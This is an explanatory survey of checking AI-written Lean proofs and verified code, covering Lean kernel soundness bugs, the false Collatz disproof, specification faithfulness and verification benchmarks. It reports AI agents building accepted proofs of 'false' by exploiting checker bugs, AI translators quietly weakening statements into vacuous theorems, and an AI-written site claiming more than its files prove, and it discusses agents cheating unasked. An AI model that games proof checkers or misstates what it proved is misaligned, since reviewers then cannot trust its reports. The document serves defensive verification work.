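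Cai and colleagues first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved this about the function. They then wrote the C version and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the function does. The third theorem matters because a small, malicious certificate could otherwise keep the operating-system kernel busy for hours. Keel starts with two budgets proportional to the input's size, deducts from them before any work whose amount depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. This makes the bound easy to prove, and no certificate in the tests exhausted a budget.

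One of the 50 rules applies equations from a table of 164, each with its own proof. Adding 13 more equations took 633 lines of Lean and did not change the checker's main proof. The proof connecting the C code to the Lean function took far more work. It has 52,398 lines for about 6,600 lines of C, or about eight lines of proof per line of code. Cai and colleagues chose the design and the theorems, and Claude Code and Gemini helped write the code and the proofs.

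Although Keel is verified, it is 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the largest 1.4% of certificates, where its median time is 55 microseconds. The gain comes mostly from storing each expression only once, which lets Keel check whether two expressions are the same by comparing two numbers. Keel uses more memory, with a median of 13 kilobytes compared with 10.

The trusted base therefore no longer includes the 50 rules or the checker's code, as in foundational proof-carrying code. It still includes the analyser that constructs the formula, the definitions of bit-vector arithmetic and of the small part of C that Keel uses, a description of seven operating-system functions, the C compiler, and a 268-line program that prints the C code. It also includes Lean, because the evidence for all three theorems is that Lean accepted their proofs.

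### The false disproof of Collatz

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Lean's official kernel checker accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

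Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that two unrelated bugs were involved. Lean lets users define types in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a nested definition, the official kernel checker builds a simpler one, but it dropped some arguments before checking their types. Nanoda did check these arguments, but its older version failed to compare a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because the official kernel ignored a part that Nanoda wrongly accepted.

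An honest user was very unlikely to run into the first bug, because the front end that translates Lean's convenient notation checks the same arguments and reports the error. Only a program that sent a definition directly to the kernel checker could trigger the bug.

Someone reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report.

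### The bug hunt

A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another such bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Only a program running in the same process as the kernel checker could exploit it. Such a program can also fake a result in cruder ways, so Lean's developers recommend checking possibly dishonest proofs in a separate process, with a tool called comparator.

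Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then went through the kernel checker with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. In the notes for the release of August 10, Lean (2026) lists six fixes for known or possible soundness bugs, including the Collatz one. Two of the six had also affected people who used comparator. The next release, on August 21, fixed more. The main errors from these weeks were quite varied:

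| Error | Location | Did nanoda accept the false proof too? |
|---|---|---|
| Some arguments in nested types escaped checking | Kernel checker | Yes, through a separate bug |
| A test for whether an expression is a proposition gave the wrong answer when a computation got stuck | Kernel checker | Yes |
| The checker combined remembered answers wrongly | Kernel checker | No |
| A count of references to a piece of memory overflowed | Lean's runtime | No |

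The third error arose from a time-saving step in the kernel checker, which stored the equalities it had found. If it had found a equal to b and b equal to c, it treated a and c as equal. That inference is mathematically sound, but the checker's equality test sometimes misses expressions that are equal, so it might reject a and c if it compared them first but accept them after the other two comparisons. Its results therefore depended on the order of the comparisons, and Lean (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent used this to construct two different proofs of "false". The same release required a newer version of an arithmetic library whose older versions sometimes miscalculated.

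Errors outside the kernel checker can mislead users as badly as errors inside it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screenshot of Lean putting check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. A bug in how Lean's runtime cut up strings caused this. The security company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

### Are separate proof objects worth their cost?

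Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, responded to the false disproof on July 30. He doubts that proof objects have ever been worth the memory they take up. He knew of no case in which an independent program had used them to catch a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel checker had missed, though their defenders cite independent checking as a benefit. The independent checker nanoda had just failed to catch such an error.

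Paulson also thinks that systems with proof objects tend to have larger kernel checkers. Lean's kernel checker treats nested types as basic, and several bugs in Rocq came from building pattern matching with recursive functions into its kernel checker. In set theory or the simpler logic of the HOL systems, developers construct such things from a few axioms instead. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot create a contradiction, because the construction lies outside the protected core. He therefore thinks that anyone who cares most about soundness should use HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He acknowledges that people have found bugs on his own side too, in Isabelle.

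De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, draws the opposite lesson. He calls it misguided to protect the kernel checker from bad definitions by restricting the programs that users can run inside Lean, as some people had suggested. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel checker has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. A proof object makes that possible. He also argues that running two independent checkers still made an attack harder, provided both were up to date, because the false disproof needed two different bugs in two programs.

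The August bugs weaken Paulson's first argument. Although AI models rather than nanoda found those bugs, a consumer who had run nanoda would have rejected both proofs based on remembered answers. De Moura reports the same of every bug that Selsam's first search found. Still, a second checker is less independent than it looks. One false proof in August passed both nanoda and the official checker, and lean4lean, a third checker, had the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the official checker's design.

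Paulson's second argument holds up better, since the bookkeeping for nested types made several of the fixes necessary. Lean's developers seem to agree at least in part, because they are now simplifying the kernel checker's logic. But a small core does not help with the problem that concerns de Moura. LCF protects theorems from other code in the same program only if that code obeys the rules of the programming language. A consumer who runs a proof script from an AI model is running the model's code. If the producer is hostile, it is safer to pass a proof object to a separate process.

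### Checkers with proofs of their own

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker whose approval would be conclusive. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he began on July 30 with a *verifying* checker, which would justify each step it took in a small system of set theory. This applies the design of a certifying compiler to the checker itself. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but the extra work for each step, which Breitner calls the "certification tax", made it too slow for practical use.

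The checker con-leche is itself *verified*, with one proof that covers all inputs. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) gives the theorem that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model turns each Lean type into a set, and a proof of a statement into a member of that statement's set. The set for "false" is empty, so con-leche can never accept a proof of "false".

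The theorem assumes that the set theory used for the model is free of contradictions. Some assumption beyond Lean's own logic is unavoidable, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Trust in the theorem also depends on the official kernel checker, which checked the proof. The circularity is limited because a bug in that checker would matter only if this proof happened to rely on it, and other checkers can examine the same proof.

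Like Keel, con-leche is faster than the program whose results it rechecks. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel checker and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

The theorem describes con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still cause errors in the compiled program. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug that affects both programs would have to exist in two unrelated compilers and runtimes. Since October, Lean has come with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. De Moura expected lean4lean to be verified within a few months.

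There is also a public contest, the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs checkers on valid and invalid proofs. It ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. By early December it had 36 entrants.

In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Such a result was especially likely to raise suspicion of a checker bug, and it came four months after the false disproof of Collatz. According to Breitner, people rushed to test the proof with con-leche.

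Much of the other mathematics that AI now produces has had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Xena considers such code important evidence but recommends several tests before anyone relies on code written by an AI. Xena adds that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

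### Have AI agents exploited such bugs unasked?

Breitner considers the worry that an AI agent would exploit a bug in Lean without being told to theoretical so far. As of December 2026, every agent he knew of that had tried to exploit one was following explicit instructions, apart from some publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky.

OpenAI's agent, though, did produce false proofs that a checker accepted when it was asked to. And one observer's experience is limited evidence about what agents do, because an accepted false proof looks like any other accepted proof unless its conclusion is known to be false or another checker rejects it. Kumar's false proof stood out because it claimed to settle a famous problem. A false lemma deep inside a long proof about software would attract much less attention, so it makes sense to run the extra checkers before anyone has caught an agent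 cheating.

### Proofs of fifty million lines

Running several checkers also becomes harder as proofs grow. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory, has over 50 million. Some Lean users are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

If con-leche's checking time grew linearly with the number of lines, it would need about half an hour for 50 million lines and eleven hours for a billion. That would be acceptable for a single check. But an external checker first needs the whole development exported to a file, and it currently rechecks everything after every change. De Moura says this approach does not scale to developments that large, and that Lean needs a compact binary format and external checkers that recheck only what has changed.

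## What if the specification does not say what was meant?

A certificate shows that an output satisfies a formal specification, but only human judgement can determine whether the specification captures what the consumer wanted. Suppose a specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't compare it with the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a sound checker can correctly accept the proof.

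### Statements that are too weak

An extra assumption can weaken a statement as much as a missing requirement can. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b) / 2, which is true whenever a and b are at least 0. If an AI model adds the assumption that both are at least 1, Lean will still accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers a = ½.

In the extreme case nothing satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem is true but *vacuous*. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, was given the false claim that the result is 51 and translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim becomes provable. Cornish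 and colleagues found such silent changes in all the specially trained translators they tested, and the problem was worst in those that translated correct statements best.

Successful compilation is therefore weak evidence that a translation is faithful. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

Working projects also contain theorems that are narrower than the claims they are meant to establish. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten sets of theorems from a public effort to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Of the five sets labeled "Proved", three established their claim in full and two established it only for particular constants.

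### Definitions that differ from the usual ones

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean compiles it without error.

This mistake does little harm, because it makes the statement false and nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, since the proof then goes through. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built an example from Goldbach's conjecture, a famous claim about sums of primes. For every even number n from 6 upwards, the conjecture requires two odd primes p and q with

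p + q = n

Karazoupis instead required the difference to be zero:

(p + q) − n = 0

In ordinary arithmetic the two conditions are equivalent. But Lean requires a function to return something for every input of the right type, so by convention subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. The second condition therefore requires only that p + q be at most n, and p = q = 3 satisfies it for every n in the range. For example, when n is 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds even though 3 + 3 is not 20.

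All six kernel checks in an online version of comparator accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6. The checkers were right to accept the proof because the theorem is true under Lean's definition of subtraction. Running more checkers protects against bugs in the kernel checkers but does not detect a misleading theorem statement.

A reader who knows Lean could spot this trick in a one-line statement, but much longer statements are harder to review. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement that the company Axiom proved in Lean with AI depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the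 *sporadic groups*, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, and it does guard against some errors. If a definition produced the wrong sporadic group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were so loose that it matched every simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove, and a proof would not reveal the mistake.

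### Machines that differ from the model

A specification for software usually depends on a model of the machine that runs it, and a theorem cannot cover what the model leaves out.

| Omitted from the model | What someone could prove | What can happen in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | A password check accepts only the right password | The check stops at the first wrong letter, so an attacker who times it needs about 200 guesses for eight letters instead of up to 200 billion |
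| Steps within an operation | Two threads that each add 1 to a counter at 0 leave it at 2 | Both read 0 before either writes, so the counter ends at 1 |
| Another processor's memory rules | On x86, no core sees a "message ready" flag before the message | On ARM, another core may see the flag first |
| Undefined behaviour | If arithmetic wraps around, the test x + 1 < x detects overflow | C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may delete the test |

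Tolmach and Klaus list similar choices for a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, someone has to decide which operations happen in a single step, whether a request for memory can fail, and whether a function that the queue calls may call the queue again. If an AI model reads the code and writes its own description in Lean, it makes these choices itself, perhaps without anyone reviewing them.

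In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In these tests, descriptions by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but around 46% for agreement with the code.

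A mechanical translator is safer, because correcting one of its rules corrects every translation that uses the rule. A comment on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* suggests writing the software in the proof assistant's own language, so that it needs no separate description. Users would still have to trust the language's compiler and runtime, where fuzzing found the buffer overflow in Lean.

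### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI model wrote it:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Someone who knows Lean and the subject reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Build it, preferably in a sandbox |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Compare the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement, and list the axioms it uses |
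| Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel checker? | Run independent checkers |

Compiling a proof can take a lot of hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. But only checking whether the formal statement matches the informal one needs human judgement.

OpenAI's October papers included 290 theorems that came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper's title could easily assume that its main theorem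 was checked.

*The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, describes asking the same questions about the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernel checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove.

### Does a formal proof vouch for the prose?

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite somewhere. The company published a proof in Lean and a 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not show that the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct.

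The paper's first example is the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every x ≥ −1. The prose proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)² and (x + 1), which are both at least 0 when x ≥ −1, and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

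This happens because the AI model revises its Lean code until the code proves the theorem. That process doesn't test whether the code follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such departures in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- **Derivatives.** In one lemma the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it adds up an infinite series in a different way.
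- **Pressure.** The paper bounds the effect of pressure using a single measure of the size of the velocity. The bound in Lean also depends on how sharply the velocity varies, and its proof uses a different argument.

They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The blow-up theorem is therefore proved, but the paper still needs ordinary review. A mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on the Lean theorem, which does not support it. The prose could also contain errors. Buzzard reports that three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

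Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it has little bearing on any particular paper, where a reader can often settle the meaning or ask the author.

Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, finds the mismatches unsurprising because he believes an AI model wrote the paper afterwards to explain the Lean proof. He argues that people should validate the Lean code instead, which is a good reply to anyone who treats the paper as the proof. But he thinks a conceptual mistake in any one of the more than 423,500 lines would invalidate the proof, and that only a team of mathematicians could rule this out.

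As Mickus and Petkevičius explain, readers must audit the final statement and the definitions it uses, but not the lemmas in between, so this second point overstates the work readers must do. For instance, an AI model might prove that log(x / x) = 0 for every real x, including x = 0. This is true in Lean because Lean defines both 0 / 0 and log 0 as 0. Such a lemma is odd, but it cannot make a faithful final statement false, since the kernel checks every step that uses it.

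Lean can help check prose when applied to individual steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this, and counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if it concerns the right step and states that step faithfully. This splits the problem of matching prose to Lean into smaller pieces, but a person or program still has to match each one.

### Who writes the statement, and who reads it?

The simplest protection is for the consumer to settle the specification before the producer starts. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined that statement. Volunteers put it in a small file that imports only Mathlib,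 and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this theorem. All four of Buzzard's questions were answered "yes" within a day, although the proof has 17 million lines.

The same release includes three statements that do not come from Mathlib. They concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the function in the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests their wording by removing one condition at a time. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. An unnecessary restriction would weaken the theorem, but this one is needed because some of the functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0.

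Even an expert consumer can write a specification that does not say what was meant. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and Charles Fefferman wrote its official statement in 2000. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that one version allows an external force to act on the fluid, and that OpenAI's proof uses a highly contrived one. Most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no such force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without one. OpenAI solved the problem as Fefferman had written it, but the mathematician Luis Silvestre says, "The most important problem is unsolved."

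*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that humans must remain responsible for checking that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Tools can help, but AI judges are not yet reliable enough to take over. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 17.9% of the cases where it judged that Lean code covered a claim, because the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made this error, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code did cover.

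Reviewers can also test a statement on cases with known answers. For the input 3, 1, 2, a specification of sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject both the empty list and 1, 2, 2. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture fails such a test at n = 20. Reviewers can test definitions this way too. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives any other number is wrong. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Lean users considered building a library of such tests, though Jason Rute thought human understanding was still the best test. As with tests of a program, these can expose errors without ruling out others.

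### Why compilers are the favourable case

Reviewing a specification is worth more when many outputs share it. A safety policy such as Java's type rules applies to every Java program, so one careful review covers them all. But such a general policy cannot express what a particular program is for, and any false rule in it affects every program whose proof uses that rule.

Compilers avoid much of this trade-off because the source program serves as the specification. The same CompCert theorem therefore covers the full behaviour of both a payroll program and a flight-control program.

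The theorem still depends on formal definitions of C and of each processor, but C and the processors exist independently of the proof, so people can test the definitions against them. Once someone corrects an error in a definition, such as the missing 16-bit limit in CompCert's PowerPC model, the correction applies to every program compiled afterward.

A new tax program has no source program to match, so its specification has to state the tax rules themselves, including how to round and how to handle unusual cases. The people who wrote the specification may be the only ones who ever read it.

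## How well does the scheme work when an AI model writes the code and the proof?

Once the consumer has a specification worth proving, an AI model can take the producer's place. The consumer states the specification as a theorem in a proof assistant and leaves gaps for the program and the proof. The model fills the gaps and runs the checker. If the checker rejects the result, the model reads the error messages, changes the proof or the program, and tries again until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

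*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that runs this loop. A user submits a Lean file in which `sorry`, Lean's placeholder, marks each missing piece. The model can test any number of steps in Lean. When it submits a finished file, comparator rebuilds the user's original in a separate project, confirms that the model has not changed the theorem or any definition the theorem uses, and rejects leftover placeholders and new axioms. Lean's kernel then checks the proof.

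| | Packet filters, 1996 | AI model with Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the consumer fixes | A safety policy for all filters | Usually a theorem for one task |
| Who writes the program | A person | The model |
| Who writes the proof | A simple prover, with some help from a person | The model |
| What the consumer derives for itself | The verification condition | The theorem, from its own copy |
| What decides | A five-page proof checker | Comparator and Lean's kernel checker |

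A producer in 1996 could also have run the checker before shipping a program, but a person had to work out what to do about a failure. The proofs have changed more, because an AI model can come up with an argument that is not built into any compiler. Necula and Lee's prover could not find loop invariants, and Touchstone mostly passed on facts it had established anyway while compiling.

Early attempts with language models were much less ambitious. Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed "proof-carrying code completions", in which the user picks a safety property from a list and the model proves that its code has it. Their prototype used GPT-4 and Dafny, a language whose verifier passes formulas to an SMT solver. In the one task they report, GPT-4 had to append a file name to a folder's path without allowing "..", which can lead out of the folder. The researchers wrote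 the formal conditions by hand. GPT-4 succeeded on its first attempt, for about 11 cents, by adding a precondition that requires the caller to supply a safe name. The verifier would also have accepted a precondition that no input could satisfy, so the researchers checked for that separately.

### Choosing a program that has a simple proof

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the proof depends on the way the program works. If the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, the theorem states that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every element.

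One program compares the first element of a list with the largest of the rest. Its proof is a short induction, because if the theorem holds for the rest of the list, one comparison shows that it holds for the whole list.

Another program goes through the list with a running maximum m, which starts as the first element. Here the same induction fails. For the list 7, 2, 5, the program sets m to 7 and then has 2, 5 left to process. The answer is 7, which is not in the remaining list, so the theorem says nothing useful about this stage. The proof needs a stronger statement about every starting value m and every remaining list:

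the result is m or an element of the list, and it is at least as large as m and every element of the list

A compiler could not derive this invariant from the program's types, which establish only that the result is a number.

P³ has the model sketch the program and the proof together, compare several such pairs, and write out the one that looks easiest to prove. Li and colleagues tested it with four AI models on three benchmarks, allowing $30 and three hours per task. The table gives the results for whichever model did best with P³ on each benchmark.

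| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent without a set method | Program first, then proof | P³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 72.0% | 67.7% | 77.2% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 39.0% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 | 108 | 13.9% | 17.6% | 22.2% |

P³ came first in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, so its advantage is probably real, although each combination ran only once and a gap of 4.6 points on Lean4Commit0 is only five tasks. P³ also scored 3 to 8 points higher than a version that planned only the program.

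One AlgoVeri task was to delete an element from a balanced search tree. An agent that first wrote the usual deletion procedure produced 6,344 lines without completing the proof. With P³, the model instead rebuilt the tree from its remaining elements and finished in 1,105 lines. Rebuilding made the proof easier but is slower to run, because it goes through every element while ordinary deletion follows a single path down the tree.

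Lean4Commit0 is harder because its tasks come from 108 real software libraries and many theorems involve several functions. In a configuration library, for example, looking up a key must return the value last stored under it, unless a setting with higher precedence overrides it. Proving this requires reasoning about the storage and lookup functions together.

### How quickly the scores have risen

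When *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2026) introduced its benchmark, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but proved only 4.9%. The gap lasted into 2026. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes GPT-5.5's scores on VeriContest, a set of Rust problems published in May, as 92% for writing code and 14% for proving supplied code correct. That benchmark has since been solved, as the paper's title indicates.

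| Benchmark | What the model does | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proves programs correct in Lean | 4.9% | 188 of 189 |
| AlgoVeri | Writes a program and its proof in Lean | 11.7% | 77 of 77 |
| NTP4VC | Proves verification conditions from existing projects | 3.0% | 585 of 600 |
| CLEVER | Writes a specification, a program and the proofs | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| DafnyBench | Restores missing annotations in Dafny programs | 68% | 92.7% |

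The later results in the first three rows are from Ganguly and colleagues in November 2026. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model with downloadable weights, without special training. The model also proved that the remaining VERINA task and nine of the NTP4VC conditions were false as stated. The early AlgoVeri figure is for GPT-5.3 Codex and comes from *AlgoVeri* (February 2026). The DafnyBench record is from *AxDafny* (2026).

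Much of the rise seems to come from letting systems revise their proofs in response to Lean's errors. Ganguly and colleagues list general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, that proved 11–20% of VERINA when allowed 128 separate attempts at each task. Every listed system that used Lean's feedback proved at least 84.7%. Some of those systems also used newer models, so feedback does not explain the whole difference.

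VERINA and AlgoVeri consist mostly of textbook functions, which a model may have seen in training. P³'s lower scores on them do not show that its method is worse than Eureka's, because Eureka received the programs for VERINA ready-made, while P³ had to write them. Li and colleagues also told their models which algorithm or speed to aim for.

The low score on CLEVER reflects flaws in the benchmark more than the limits of the models. The benchmark requires a model to turn an English description into a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) judged 80 of the 161 hidden specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The descriptions in 13 further entries allowed another reasonable reading. The best agent completed up to 96.2% of the tasks in which the hidden specification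 and the rest of the entry were sound.

CLEVER is also part of the largest collection, the 12,504 specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). When the collection was released, models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny. The paper also reports an often-quoted 96% for DafnyBench, but that figure combines the successes of several models. The best single model reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

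Existing programs remain harder to verify. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) mechanically translated 159 Rust programs into Lean and asked eight agents to prove hand-written specifications of them, with a limit of 100 tool calls for most agents. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73% overall and half of the larger programs. None of the others reached 20%, and the older Opus 4.5 proved 3.8%. These programs were not designed with a proof in mind, and an agent could not switch to an algorithm that was easier to verify, as P³ does.

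### GPU programs with the theorem fixed in advance

AI models now write many of the small, fast programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic in other AI models. Developers usually test such a program by comparing its output with that of a slower reference version in PyTorch, a widely used library. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that the two programs agree.

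The theorem has the same form for every program. If S is the function that the PyTorch version computes, then for every input x and every starting state of the GPU that holds x in the agreed places:

the program finishes without a fault, and the output it leaves in memory is S(x)

Fixed definitions build the theorem's statement from the task's list of inputs, outputs and launch settings before LARK receives the GPU program, so no AI agent can word it to suit a proof. A separate proof shows that a suitable starting state exists for every input, so the theorem is never vacuously true.

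A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a proof that considered every possible order of their steps would be hopelessly large. LARK's model of the GPU therefore runs them one after another between *barriers*, instructions at which threads wait for one another. This gives the right answer only if the order does not matter. The first thing to prove is thus that the program has no *data race*. Let W(t) be the memory cells that thread t writes between two barriers, and R(t) those it reads. For any two different threads t and u, the proof must show that

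W(t) ∩ W(u) = ∅ and W(t) ∩ R(u) = ∅

In one example, threads multiply two matrices by copying a slab of each into shared memory, multiplying the slabs, and copying the next ones. If the AI model omits the barrier before the next copy, one thread can overwrite a slab that another is still reading. The program, about 300 lines long, may still pass every test because the reading threads may always finish in time on a particular GPU. In LARK, the proof that the program has no data races fails and identifies two threads that access the same cell.

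An AI agent then groups the low-level instructions into loops and segments so that later proofs can use induction. It also proves that the grouped version behaves like the original. Finally, agents prove that the grouped version computes S. A bad grouping only makes a proof fail. On one complicated program, skipping the grouping increased the input by 29%.

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same AI-written programs to verify, one per task and language, so the results measure proving rather than the whole loop of writing and repair.

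| Programs | Model | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 12 single operations, in each of three GPU languages | GLM 5.3 | 10, 10 and 9 |
| The same 12 | GPT-6 Luna | 3 in each language |
| 5 combined operations from language models | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| The same 5 | GLM 5.3 | 1 |
| 10 programs from open-source libraries | GLM 5.3 or Opus 5.5 | 9 |

The tenth library program had a real race, in which one thread read a neighbouring cell while another was writing to it. The program discarded the value it read, so its output was right and no test could reveal the problem. LARK rejects such harmless races along with harmful ones. The researchers adapted all ten library programs before verification, for instance by treating 64-bit indices as 32-bit ones, so the theorems are about the adapted versions.

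They also introduced single errors into verified programs, such as a wrong operator or a missing barrier, and LARK rejected all 42. The verified programs are also fast. In PTX, the lowest-level NVIDIA language tested, they ran faster than the fastest vendor library in 11 of the 14 cases where one existed.

With GLM 5.3, each verified single operation in PTX or CUDA cost about $73, counting failed runs. Spending limits ranged from $50 to $200 per program, depending on the model and task.

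The consumer no longer has to trust the GPU program or the agents that wrote its proof, but several other things remain in the trusted base:

| Trusted part | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|
| The description of the GPU and its operations | Zhang and colleagues fixed it once per language and compared the operations with real GPUs on random values |
| The Lean version of the PyTorch reference | An AI agent wrote it without seeing the GPU program, and tests compare it with the original |
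| The list of inputs, outputs and launch settings | It comes from the task, and each certificate quotes it |
| The argument that race-free threads can run in any order | This is established theory, but not proved in Lean |
| Lean | Other kernel checkers can examine the same proof |

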